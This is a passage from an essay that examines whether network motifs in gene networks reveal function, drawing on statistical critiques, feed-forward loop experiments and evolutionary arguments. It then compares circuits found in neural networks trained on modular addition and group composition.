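The calculation can go wrong even when the choice of what to hold fixed is sensible. In *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology*, Fodor, Brand and colleagues (2020) examined the assumptions behind the standard software.

One assumption is that a pattern's counts in the randomized networks follow a normal distribution. Researchers rely on it because they often test many patterns at once. A pattern's p-value is the probability that a randomized network contains it at least as often as the real network does. There are more than 1.5 million possible six-node patterns, so about one of them should have a p-value of one in a million or less by chance alone. To separate such flukes from real findings, researchers have to distinguish p-values like 10^-6 and 10^-10, and measuring the smaller one directly would take around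 10 billion randomized networks. Instead, they usually calculate a Z-score from a much smaller sample and use the normal distribution to convert it to a p-value.

Fodor and colleagues found patterns in the *E. coli* gene network whose counts did not follow a bell curve. They also constructed networks in which the counts cluster around several separate values. In such cases, a more extreme count can be more likely than a less extreme one, and a p-value derived from a Z-score has no clear meaning. One of their examples is a Z-score of 2,011.9 from a published study of fruit fly proteins. On a bell curve, this corresponds to a p-value of about 10^-878,959. But a network can be rewired in only a finite number of ways, which limits how small its p-values can be. A crude lower bound for this network is 10^-20,538.

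Another assumption is that each pattern provides separate evidence. In the randomized *E. coli* networks, the counts of two three-node patterns, the feed-forward loop and the out-star, had a correlation of −0.999. In an out-star, X acts on two nodes that do not act on each other. With each node's number of edges fixed, almost every extra feed-forward loop means one fewer out-star, so software that tests the two patterns separately will report the same finding twice. The same trade-off between triangles and open patterns links the numbers in a significance profile.

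The randomized networks can also be a poor sample of the possible networks. Fodor and colleagues ran edge swapping four times on the same *E. coli* network, took 10,000 randomized networks from each run and tested the same pattern. The p-value ranged from 0.011, which would fail the usual 1% cutoff, to 10^-29. They attributed this to correlation between samples. Each randomized network is only a limited number of swaps away from the last, and a whole run can stay among similar networks. Ten thousand such samples may be about as informative as far fewer independent ones.

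A pattern's statistical significance can also depend on the measure used, since some programs report how often a pattern occurs and others report its share of all patterns of the same size. Fodor and colleagues found that the two measures gave very different p-values for some patterns in *E. coli* metabolism. They also devised a network in which a pattern can be over-represented on one measure only if it is under-represented on the other.

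The criticism is most serious for searches through thousands of larger patterns, for rankings by Z-score and for any result based on a single run. It also applies to studies that accept almost every pattern, such as one Fodor and colleagues mention that declared 12 of the 13 possible three-node patterns to be motifs. It is less serious for Milo and colleagues, who applied their 1% cutoff to a direct tally of randomized networks, a method that does not assume a bell curve or need an enormous sample. The four conflicting p-values are also not a direct test of the 2002 result, because Fodor and colleagues used a newer and larger *E. coli* network, with 1,620 nodes instead of 424.

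### Whether the excess is real

Konagurthu and Lesk (2008), in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, reanalysed the original *E. coli* network and could not reproduce the central result. They found the same 40 feed-forward loops, but their randomized networks contained 24.1 ± 12.3, compared with 7 ± 3 in the original study. The Z-score fell from 10 to 1.29, which is not significant. In a yeast network with 997 feed-forward loops, the randomized average was 993.5.

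The randomization method does not seem to explain Konagurthu and Lesk's results, because they repeated the *E. coli* test with edge swapping and got similar ones. Their original method cut every edge in half and joined the loose ends at random. That technique has a known bias, which Itzkovitz, Milo and colleagues acknowledged in *Reply to "Comment on 'Subgraphs in random networks'"*.

Self-regulation may explain part of the gap. Konagurthu and Lesk describe the network as having 577 interactions, including the 58 cases of self-regulation that Milo and colleagues left out. If the shuffle included those 58, it would have turned most of them into edges between different operons. Many of those edges would have connected one transcription factor to another, a connection that every feed-forward loop requires.

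Stronger evidence came from a method that does not depend on shuffling. Stivala and Lomi (2021), in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, borrowed an approach that social scientists use for networks of people. An exponential random graph model assigns a probability to every possible network on a given set of nodes:

Pr(X = x) = (1/κ(θ)) · exp(Σ_A θ_A z_A(x))

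Here x is one network. Each A is a small configuration, such as a single edge, a star or a triangle, and z_A(x) measures how much of it the network contains. The weight θ_A controls how strongly the configuration affects the network's probability, and κ(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the real network as probable as possible.

The model works like a regression that predicts each edge. If adding an edge would raise z_A by one and change nothing else, the odds of that edge change by a factor of e^θ_A. A positive weight therefore means the configuration is more common than the rest of the model predicts. Because the fit estimates all the weights together, the researcher does not need to assume that overlapping patterns are independent.

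Stivala and Lomi's model of the 2002 *E. coli* network included weights for hubs, nodes with no inputs or no outputs, and open chains of the form X → Y → Z. It also had a weight for closing such a chain with a direct edge from X to Z, which creates a feed-forward loop. This closing weight was 2.9 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 5.0). In a similar model of the yeast gene network, it was 2.3 (0.5 to 4.1). It remained positive in every version of both models, although in one yeast version the interval began at 0.04. Networks simulated from the fitted models also contained realistic numbers of feed-forward loops.

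The model did not include the bi-fan, so Stivala and Lomi used the fitted model as a null model and simulated 100 networks from it. Both real networks contained far more bi-fans than the simulated ones. This excess remains after allowing for the excess of feed-forward loops, but bi-fan counts can overstate how often the pattern arose separately. Konagurthu and Lesk point to two yeast transcription factors that share 119 targets. Any two of those targets form a bi-fan with the two factors, so this one group contributes 7,021 bi-fans.

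The rarity of three-node feedback loops in gene networks turned out to need no special explanation. The *E. coli* network has none, and 100 simulated networks had only one among them, even though the model contained no weight for or against such loops. Some researchers had called the loop an "anti-motif", a pattern that selection works against, because gene networks contain so few.

Konagurthu and Lesk had already explained why. Consider a hub with m incoming and n outgoing edges, and add an edge at random between two of its neighbours. If both neighbours act on the hub, or the hub acts on both, the new triangle must be a feed-forward loop. Only when one neighbour is on each side can it be a feedback loop, and then only half the time. The ratio of the two probabilities is

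P(feed-forward) / P(feedback) = 1 + (m − 1)/n + (n − 1)/m

When a hub has 2 incoming and 20 outgoing edges, 91% of the new triangles are feed-forward loops and 9% are feedback loops. Hubs in gene networks usually have far more outgoing than incoming edges, so we should expect a shortage of feedback loops.

Stivala and Lomi could also test the objection about closeness in one case, a network of 11,517 human proteins, by adding a term for pairs found in the same part of the cell. Such pairs were more likely to interact, but the weight for triangles barely changed, from 1.70 to 1.69. Location was known for only 53% of the proteins, so the control was incomplete.

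The method has limits. Models that count triangles directly usually fail to converge, so Stivala and Lomi used a measure that gives less weight to each additional triangle on the same edge. This tests whether open chains tend to close, which is slightly different from testing whether feed-forward loops are over-represented. They also adjusted some settings of the yeast model by hand until it fitted well. They could not fit a model with triangles to the male worm's nervous system, so the kind of network that started the dispute remains untested by this method. For the gene networks of *E. coli* and yeast, though, the excess of feed-forward loops and bi-fans is now hard to dismiss as a by-product of hubs or of counting patterns one at a time.

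### Over-represented and selected are different claims

Even if a motif really is more common than chance, selection may not be the cause. Konagurthu and Lesk distinguish two meanings of the claim that selection favoured a motif. It may mean that evolution favours feed-forward loops in general because the pattern is good at some task, or that one particular loop does something useful at one point in the network. Counting cannot settle the claim about a particular loop, since a pattern that occurs only once may be essential to the cell. An excess would be some evidence for the general claim, but only after researchers have ruled out other causes.

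One such cause is selection on single edges. Each of the three connections in a loop may be useful to the cell on its own, so the loop may appear even if it gives no advantage as a unit. *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?* makes this point after examining the loops individually and finding some much more unexpected than others. Loops in which Y regulates few genes looked like products of selection, but even that selection might have been unrelated to the loop's supposed function.

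Another possible cause is the way genomes change. In *If our genes are wired like circuits*, the science writer Carl Zimmer describes "Feed Forward Loop Circuits as a Side Effect of Genome Evolution", a paper in which a Dutch team modelled the evolution of a gene network to see whether feed-forward loops could become abundant without selection favouring them.

How a pattern arose matters less for a catalog of circuits than it does in biology. An entry could be useful even if its pattern arose as a side effect, as long as the pattern does the same thing wherever it occurs. But finding a pattern more often than chance predicts cannot establish that either, because the toy grid of 900 nodes had the right motifs and computed nothing.

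Artzy-Randrup and colleagues suggested that a better test of selection in gene networks would be to check whether distantly related species tend to use the same motif for the same job, such as controlling the production of a particular protein. This would require network maps from several organisms.

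## From wiring to function: what a motif does in a cell

Biologists find out what a motif does by writing equations for its behaviour and checking them in living cells. The feed-forward loop is the best example, because researchers predicted a specific behaviour from equations and then measured it in bacteria. If this method worked as well for every motif, the third premise of the catalog argument would hold, and an observer could tell from a pattern what the network computes.

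### A delay in one direction

In the most common feed-forward loop in *E. coli*, X activates Y, and X and Y both activate Z. The wiring diagram does not show how Z combines its two inputs. Z might need both X and Y (an AND gate) or only one of them (an OR gate).

Consider the AND gate, and suppose a signal activates X at time zero, when the cell contains no Y. The cell then makes Y at a constant rate β. It loses Y in proportion to the amount present, at rate α, through breakdown and through dilution as the cell grows:

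dY/dt = β − αY

Y therefore climbs towards a steady level, Y_st = β/α, along the curve

Y(t) = Y_st (1 − e^(−αt))

Z stays off until Y reaches K, the concentration it needs to activate Z. Setting Y(T) = K and solving for T gives the delay:

T = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − K/Y_st)]

If K is half of Y_st, the delay is ln 2/α, or one half-life of Y. If K is 90% of Y_st, the delay is 3.3 half-lives. If K is above Y_st, Z never turns on.

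A signal that ends before T has no effect on Z. For example, if Y has a half-life of 30 minutes and K is half of Y_st, a 20-minute pulse brings Y to only 37% of its steady level, and Z stays off. But when a long signal ends, X becomes inactive and the AND gate closes immediately, however much Y is left. Biologists call this a sign-sensitive delay, because the circuit delays the response when a signal starts but not when it ends. This prevents a cell from responding to a brief fluctuation, while still letting it stop promptly when a sustained signal ends.

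An OR gate moves the delay to the other step. X alone now switches Z on at once. When the signal ends, Y keeps Z on until it has decayed from Y_st to K, which takes

T_off = (1/α) ln(Y_st/K)

This is again one half-life if K is half of Y_st. The circuit now responds to brief pulses and ignores brief interruptions.

Both formulas assume that Z switches sharply at the threshold. In biocircuits' *Analysis of feedforward loops*, a chapter from an open course on genetic circuits, simulations with gradual responses still show a delay, though a shorter one. Changing the relative amounts of X needed to activate Z and Y by a factor of 1,000 changed the delay only about threefold.

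### Two experiments in *E. coli*

Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, looked for this behaviour in the arabinose system, where Crp is X, AraC is Y and the araBAD operon is Z. Crp becomes active when it binds cAMP, a small molecule that signals a lack of glucose. The researchers suddenly added or removed cAMP and tracked the response with a fluorescent protein. *Statistical model comparison applied to common network motifs* (2010) explains that they kept arabinose plentiful so that all the AraC in the cell was active.

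For comparison, they used the operon for digesting lactose, which Crp activates directly. A repressor normally controls this operon too, but a chemical called IPTG put it out of action. The measurements, as biocircuits digitized them from the original plots, give these approximate times:

| Response | Lactose operon (direct only) | Arabinose operon (feed-forward loop) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal on: time to reach 10% of the final level | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
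| Signal on: time to reach 40% of the final level | 29 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Signal off: time to fall to 50% | 33 minutes | 34 minutes |

The feed-forward loop switched on 10 to 13 minutes late and switched off almost exactly on time, as expected with an AND gate. But the two operons differ in more than their wiring, so something else about the arabinose genes might have caused the lag.

A later experiment had a better control. In *A coherent feed-forward loop with a SUM input function prolongs flagella expression*, Kalir, Mangan and Alon (2005) studied the genes *E. coli* uses to build its flagella, the filaments it swims with. In this system, Z adds its two inputs together, much like an OR gate. The researchers compared normal cells with mutants that lacked the gene for Y. The mutants had the same target gene as the normal cells but only the direct path.

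When the researchers switched on X, output in both kinds of cell reached 47% of its final level after about 85 minutes. When they switched X off, output in the normal cells was still at 90% after 77 minutes, compared with 62% in the mutants. The indirect path therefore delays switching off, as the theory predicts for this gate.

These results are impressive for the mathematics but less encouraging for inferring function from wiring, because the arabinose and flagella systems contain the same pattern with the same signs yet delay opposite steps.

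### Signs, gates and rates

A feed-forward loop's function also depends on whether each edge activates or represses its target. In *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif*, Mangan and Alon (2003) analysed all eight combinations and found that the four coherent types delay Z's response to steps in one direction, while the four incoherent types speed it up. In the most common incoherent type, X activates both Y and Z, but Y represses Z. Production of Z starts at a high rate and slows as Y builds up, so Z reaches its final level sooner than it would at a constant, lower rate. *Incoherent FFL Accelerates Response* (2006) describes this effect in the system that *E. coli* uses to digest galactose.

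Both kinds of feed-forward loop are common. According to biocircuits, the all-activating type makes up 46% of the feed-forward loops in *E. coli*, and the most common incoherent type makes up 37%. Incoherent loops of all types make up about 45%, although they were only 6 of the 40 loops in the 2002 map. An entry that gave the wiring without signs would therefore cover many circuits that delay a response and many that speed one up.

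Even the signs and the gate may not settle the matter. Yang, Rousseau and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*, replaced the idealized gate with a model of how often X and Y occupy the DNA beside Z. They compared the all-activating loop with a circuit in which Y stays constant, and measured the average difference in timing:

⟨Δt⟩ = (1/(Z_f − Z_i)) ∫ Θ(t) dt

Here Z_i and Z_f are the levels of Z before and after the step, and Θ(t) is the gap between the two circuits' outputs at time t. The integral runs from the step onwards, and a negative result means a delay. In the worked example, the loop was slower than the comparison circuit both when the signal came on and when it went off. The size of the delay depended on production rates, on how strongly X and Y help each other to bind, and on the levels before and after the step. These calculations do not overturn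 the arabinose measurements, but they suggest that a delay in only one direction is a special case.

Summaries of the motif often omit these conditions. *Description of chemical systems by means of response functions* (2025), for instance, calls the all-activating loop a sign-sensitive delay element, and its equations assume an AND gate by multiplying X by Y. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* (2021) is more explicit and attributes the loop's main behaviours to the difference in delay between the direct and indirect paths and to the logic with which Z combines them.

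The bi-fan, the other motif in both *E. coli* and yeast, has no comparable signature behaviour. In *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) modelled it with about 30 differential equations covering transcription factor binding and the production of RNA and protein. They took four versions with different signs from yeast and added a fifth with the same signs as one of the four but a different gate. They tested steady inputs, simultaneous one-hour pulses and successive pulses.

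A study of the bi-fan motif that used the same kinetic parameters throughout found "no characteristic behaviour for the motif". In one version, each target had one activator and one repressor, and the circuit passed its two inputs through as two outputs. In two others, every edge was activating, but one produced output only when both inputs were present, while the other produced it when either was. A single input therefore produced output in one of these circuits but not the other, even though their wiring and signs were identical.

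Ingram and colleagues concluded that finding a motif reveals little about its function without binding rates or measurements over time, which were hard to collect for whole networks. Their model is simpler than a real cell, but they reasonably argued that this strengthens their conclusion, because real bi-fans are likely to vary even more in their behavior.

### Many functions per pattern, many patterns per function

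A few examples cannot show whether this looseness is typical, so Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, examined every possible three-gene circuit in a simple model. Each gene is either on or off, and its next state depends on the current states of all three genes. A gene's rule is a table with eight entries, one for each combination of states. The three tables have 24 entries in total, each on or off, which makes 2^24 = 16,777,216 circuits.

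The tables also determine the wiring, since an edge exists only if changing one gene can change the next state of another. Payne and Wagner included self-regulation but ignored whether an edge activates or represses, which sorted the circuits into 104 patterns. They defined a function as a starting state paired with the steady state the circuit settles into. They also counted combinations of these pairs, because a circuit may behave differently from different starting states, which gave 32,399 possible functions.

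Every pattern had at least 12 functions, half had about 1,000 or more, and the fully connected pattern had 28,990. Circuits with the same pattern were spread across these functions without one main function. Even in the fully connected pattern, no function accounted for more than about 2% of the circuits. Patterns also shared functions, with 77% available to more than one pattern and eight available to all 104.

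The feed-forward loop had 64 functions, the same number as three unconnected genes. This follows from the definition of a function. Nothing regulates X in this pattern, so X takes a fixed value, then Y does, and then Z. Each circuit therefore ends in the same state wherever it starts. With eight possible starting states and eight possible end states, there are 64 pairs. The definition covers where a circuit ends up but not how long it takes to get there, so Payne and Wagner's count has no bearing on the delay that Mangan and colleagues measured.

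The three-node feedback loop has 12 functions, the fewest of any pattern, and is more predictable than that number suggests. If the loop has an even number of repressing edges, it has two opposite steady states. It stays in either one if it starts there, and cycles forever from any other state. If the number is odd, it always cycles. All 12 functions therefore act as a simple memory, in which the circuit holds the state it is already in.

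In *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, Ahnert and Fink (2016) gave a more general version of this reply. They argued for a higher-level definition of function and applied it to the same 104 patterns, using two measures. The first, basin entropy, describes how a circuit's starting states divide among its long-run outcomes. It is zero if every start leads to the same outcome, as in the feed-forward loop, and higher if the starts divide evenly among several. The second is the variety of cycle lengths a pattern can produce. They found that structure determines such fundamental properties.

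The two results are compatible. A biologist can tell from a circuit's wiring that it will settle into a stable state, or that it could store a memory, without knowing which genes will end up on. A catalog could record such general tendencies fairly safely, but they are much less informative than a statement of what a circuit does.

Although a circuit's wiring alone rules out few functions, Payne and Wagner also found that knowing several functions a circuit must perform can rule out most wirings. On average, 89% of the patterns could perform a given function, but only 42% could perform a given combination of two, and most combinations of more than three were possible with only one pattern.

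### Motifs in their surroundings

All of these models treat a motif as isolated, but in a cell it almost never is. Mazurie, Bottani and Vergassola (2005), in *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs*, studied a yeast network that combined gene regulation with binding between proteins. It contained 504 occurrences of motifs, and all but four shared genes or edges with another occurrence. Together they involved 256 genes, compared with the 1,487 they would have involved if none had overlapped.

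Mazurie and colleagues then tested whether evolution preserves motifs. Genes that need one another to do a job should tend to be kept or lost together, so they checked whether the genes in each occurrence were all present or all absent in four related yeast species. The 481 three-gene occurrences of motifs were not significantly more likely to be kept or lost as a unit than the full set of 9,962 connected three-gene patterns (χ² = 4.454, p = 0.348).

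One study examined pathways that biologists already understood in detail, including the one that protects yeast against drugs. In that pathway, the genes PDR1 and PDR3 form eight feed-forward loops with their shared targets. But the two proteins respond to different signals and are not always active at the same time. The link between them is weak, and nobody had shown that they cooperate at their targets, so the conditions for a delay are missing. The loops appear on the map because it combines interactions from different times and conditions.

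In the pathway for making the amino acid methionine, three proteins always act together as a single complex, but the network shows them as separate nodes and so contains three motifs that do not physically exist. In the other pathways, too, the main processing happened outside the motifs, for example through chemical changes to proteins or by keeping a protein out of the nucleus. Mazurie and colleagues acknowledged that they had only a few cases and that others might look different, as the arabinose system does.

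The conservation result is less persuasive than the pathways. Ward and Thornton (2007) found in *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity* that binding sites in the DNA beside yeast genes change quickly. A species could therefore keep using feed-forward loops while replacing the genes in them. Testing whether particular genes stay together would miss this.

### By-product or adaptation

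If motifs often do nothing special, something other than usefulness must explain why they are so common. In 2006, Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde suggested that motifs are spandrels. In architecture, a spandrel is the roughly triangular space beside an arch. Builders may decorate it, but it is there because arches leave gaps. On this view, motifs are by-products of genomes growing by copying genes and rewiring the copies. Otto Cordero and Paulien Hogeweg, the researchers behind the Dutch simulation in Zimmer's article, took a similar view of feed-forward loops.

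An accidental gene duplication can easily create many motifs at once. Suppose a cell copies the gene for a transcription factor with 20 targets. At first, the copy binds the same 20 targets, so the duplication creates 20 × 19/2 = 190 bi-fans, one for each pair of targets. If one of the two factors then comes to regulate the other, that new edge creates 20 feed-forward loops, one for each shared target.

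Ward and Thornton could look for this in real data because an ancestor of baker's yeast duplicated its whole genome around 100 million years ago. They found 442 pairs of transcription factors with far more shared targets than expected, and these pairs contained 68% of all the bi-fans in the network. The 442 pairs included nine of the 17 that survived from the duplication. Counting indirect effects, Ward and Thornton traced almost a fifth of the bi-fans in these groups to the duplication. Feed-forward loops were also concentrated, with 61% in just 43 groups.

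This supports only part of the by-product account, since most of the groups did not come directly from gene duplication. Ward and Thornton also randomized only the edges between transcription factors, and feed-forward loops were still over-represented. They found that one factor was more likely to regulate another if the two shared many targets, and took this as evidence of selection for the loop. That is plausible, but selection on single edges could produce the same statistics.

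An earlier study by Gavin Conant and Andreas Wagner offers a different argument for adaptation. *Evolutionary conservation and over-representation of functionally enriched network patterns* (Meshi, Shlomi and Ruppin, 2007) summarizes their finding that the motifs in *E. coli* and yeast probably arose independently among unrelated genes, rather than through repeated copying of one ancestral circuit. We would expect repeated independent origins if the wiring were useful. But the motifs could still be a by-product, because copying one transcription factor can create new motifs without copying a whole circuit.

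Simulations can test whether selection can produce the loop. Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues (2019), in *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology*, simulated the evolution of gene networks with realistic mutations, including the weak binding sites that arise easily by chance. Working feed-forward loops evolved readily when they selected for networks that ignored short, spurious signals, but not in control runs without this selection. This result may differ from the by-product account partly because the two sides count different things, since a loop can have the right wiring without being able to filter anything.

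Another solution also evolved in these simulations, a four-node "diamond" in which X acts on Z along two paths, each with one intermediate. This is the bi-parallel pattern from the food webs. Both paths are the same length, but one can be faster if its genes respond more quickly. The same function thus evolved with two different wirings, and in the diamond it depended on response rates, which a wiring diagram does not show.

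Meshi and colleagues found the most mixed results. They examined five versions of the yeast network, each containing only the interactions active in one condition, such as stress or DNA damage. For every three-node pattern, they tested whether its genes tended to have the same biological role in a standard database. The genes in some patterns clearly did, which suggests that small patterns can identify real working groups of genes. But these were not the over-represented patterns. The feed-forward loop was over-represented in three conditions, and its genes shared roles significantly often in only one of them, an overlap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.28).

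Shared roles are an indirect measure of function, since three genes can serve the same process even if the wiring between them doesn't matter. Still, the result separates two claims that early work on motifs had joined. Small patterns may well have functions, but comparing their counts with those in randomized networks is a poor way to find out which ones do.

### What a motif entry is worth

Some researchers still describe motifs much as the 2002 papers did. *Exploring Emergent Properties in Enzymatic Reaction Networks*, a 2024 review, calls them "the smallest functional units". For the feed-forward loop, the evidence supports a more conditional description, in which each additional fact allows a sharper prediction:

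| What a biologist knows about the loop | What follows |
|---|---|
| The wiring alone | X reaches Z by two paths, so Z may respond early, late or in two stages |
| Also the signs, all activating | Y is likely to delay Z in at least one direction |
| Also the gate | AND mainly delays switching on, and OR mainly delays switching off |
| Also the rates and thresholds | How long the delay lasts and which pulses the cell ignores |

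Even the last row applies only if X and Y are active in the same cell at the same time, which was not always true of PDR1 and PDR3. In biology today, a motif entry is therefore a hypothesis about what a circuit might do. It is still useful, and Mangan and colleagues used it to decide which experiment to run and what result to expect. But a biologist who finds the same wiring in another organism has to establish the signs, the gate and the rates before using the entry to predict anything.

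Those facts take a lot of work to obtain in a cell, where each rate may require its own experiment. Researchers can get them more easily from a neural network because they can read every weight directly and run the network on any input.

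## What counts as the same circuit in two neural networks

A researcher who can read every weight in two networks still has to decide how closely two circuits must match to count as the same one. They can match at several levels:

| Level | Two networks match if |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | they give the same output for every input |
| Algorithm | they reach the output through the same intermediate steps |
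| Features | they represent the same properties of the input |
| Arrangement of components | corresponding heads, neurons or layers do the same jobs and connect in the same way |
| Weights, up to symmetry | one set of weights turns into the other through changes that never affect the output |

The last level allows for symmetry because weights that look very different can define the same function. Renumbering the neurons in a layer leaves the function unchanged. If a neuron uses ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the function unchanged. A match at one level does not guarantee a match at another, since two networks can share features and still combine them differently.

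A catalog needs to describe each circuit by its features or its arrangement of components, which researchers can measure in an unfamiliar model to look the circuit up. It also needs to give the algorithm to explain the circuit, because researchers can't otherwise predict what the circuit will do with inputs nobody has tried. Matching circuits by behaviour alone is too loose, since it would group a network that had memorized every answer with one that calculates them. Separately trained networks would almost never have matching weights, so a catalog that required them would be too strict and would need an entry for each network.

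Small networks trained on arithmetic are useful for testing these levels because the mathematics of the task is fully known. Researchers can derive what a mechanism should look like and compare it with the weights.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number P. A clock does this with P = 12, where three hours after 10 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorized those pairs. After around 10,000 passes through them, it also began to get the other pairs right. The researchers worked out how it did so:

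1. The network turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which place it on a circle at angle wa. Here w = 2πk/P, and the whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far apart consecutive numbers sit.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, using the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute the score cos(w(a+b−c)). A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer scores highest.
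4. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the scores.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7. With k = 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. The number 3 sits at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. Their sum is 411.4°, a full turn plus 51.4°, which is the position of 1. The scores for all seven answers are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
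| Score with k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but using both widens its margin over the next-best answer from 0.38 to 1.60. The wider margin matters more for larger P. With P = 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would give the next-best answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer.

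Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's real scores. Ablating these frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved it.

Other researchers have found the same features many times. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a very different kind of network, an image generator that produces a picture of the sum.

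### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can both represent numbers as points on a circle and still use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed, equal attention weights. Both placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues' method, which Zhong and colleagues named the clock, has to multiply values that come from the two inputs. Ordinary attention can do this, but fixed attention can only add the inputs together. The network with fixed attention instead used a method the researchers called the pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle:

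midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The line through the centre on which the midpoint lies depends on a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b. The MLP layer needs only operations like absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, to turn the midpoint into approximately this score:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the gap between the inputs. The right answer still scores highest, but its lead shrinks as the two numbers get closer to opposite sides of the circle. Three sums that all equal 1 modulo 7 show the difference for k = 1:

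| Sum | Clock score for the answer 1 | Pizza score for the answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

If two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, their midpoint is the centre, which gives no information about their sum. A pizza network makes up for this by using several circles, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left such a network only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

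To tell the methods apart automatically, the researchers calculated a ratio they called distance irrelevance, which is how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same gap, divided by how much it varies overall. The ratio is near 0 if the gap explains almost all of the variation. It was 0.17 in the pizza network and 0.85 in the clock network. When the researchers isolated each of the pizza network's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

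Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention from one design's level to the other's. Networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Some networks near the boundary may have used both methods at once, and many others used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task met the researchers' strict criterion for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the rest, the numbers' embeddings lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left these networks for later study.

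A recognition test that looked only for circles would put the clock and pizza algorithms in the same catalog entry and miss many networks that add correctly.

### One family of solutions, different members

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studies a family of related tasks called group composition. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a clock hand or the ways of reordering five objects. In the group composition task, a network receives two operations and must output the single operation that has the same effect as doing both. When the operations are rotations, this task is modular addition. The reorderings of five objects form a group called S₅, which has 120 members, and the result of combining two of them can depend on their order.

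The proposed algorithm relies on representation theory. A representation, in this sense, assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two operations. An irreducible representation is one that cannot be split into smaller ones, and every finite group has a fixed list of them. The simplest useful one for S₅, the sign representation, assigns +1 to a reordering made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. With ρ standing for a representation, the algorithm has three steps:

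1. Turn the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal and c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c. The score is largest when the product is the identity matrix, as it is when c = ab.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)). The clock is therefore a special case, and each of its frequencies corresponds to one irreducible representation.

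Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random starts for each, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. But the networks did not all use the same representations. Of 50 MLPs trained on S₅ from different random starts, most learned two representations, typically the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation. Others learned more, or different ones, and the order in which they learned them also varied.

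The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality, in which models share common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways, and against strong universality, in which models share the same features and circuits. Barez and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. By this distinction, the S₅ networks use the same algorithm but have different features.

So studying one network is not enough to know what is inside another. Chughtai and colleagues still hoped for a "periodic table" of universal features. Their result suggests that each entry could describe a family and list its possible members, and a researcher would then check which of them a given network had learned.

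### Two explanations of the same networks

Within a year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) disputed the algorithm itself in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They repeated the set-up for S₅ and S₆, the groups of reorderings of five and six objects, and found no matrix multiplication except in the trivial case of the sign representation, where it means multiplying +1s and −1s. They found that the neurons sort reorderings into cosets. For example, the 120 reorderings of five objects form five cosets of 24, according to where they move one particular object.

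Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two reorderings of five objects together move a certain object to a certain final place. They do so only if the first moves the object to some intermediate place and the second moves whatever is there to the final place. The neuron adds two numbers, one that depends on where the first reordering sends the object and one that depends on the place whose contents the second reordering moves to the final place. Each number can be 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and they sum to zero only if those two places are the same, which means that the object reaches the final place. There are 25 combinations of object and final place, and together they identify any reordering.

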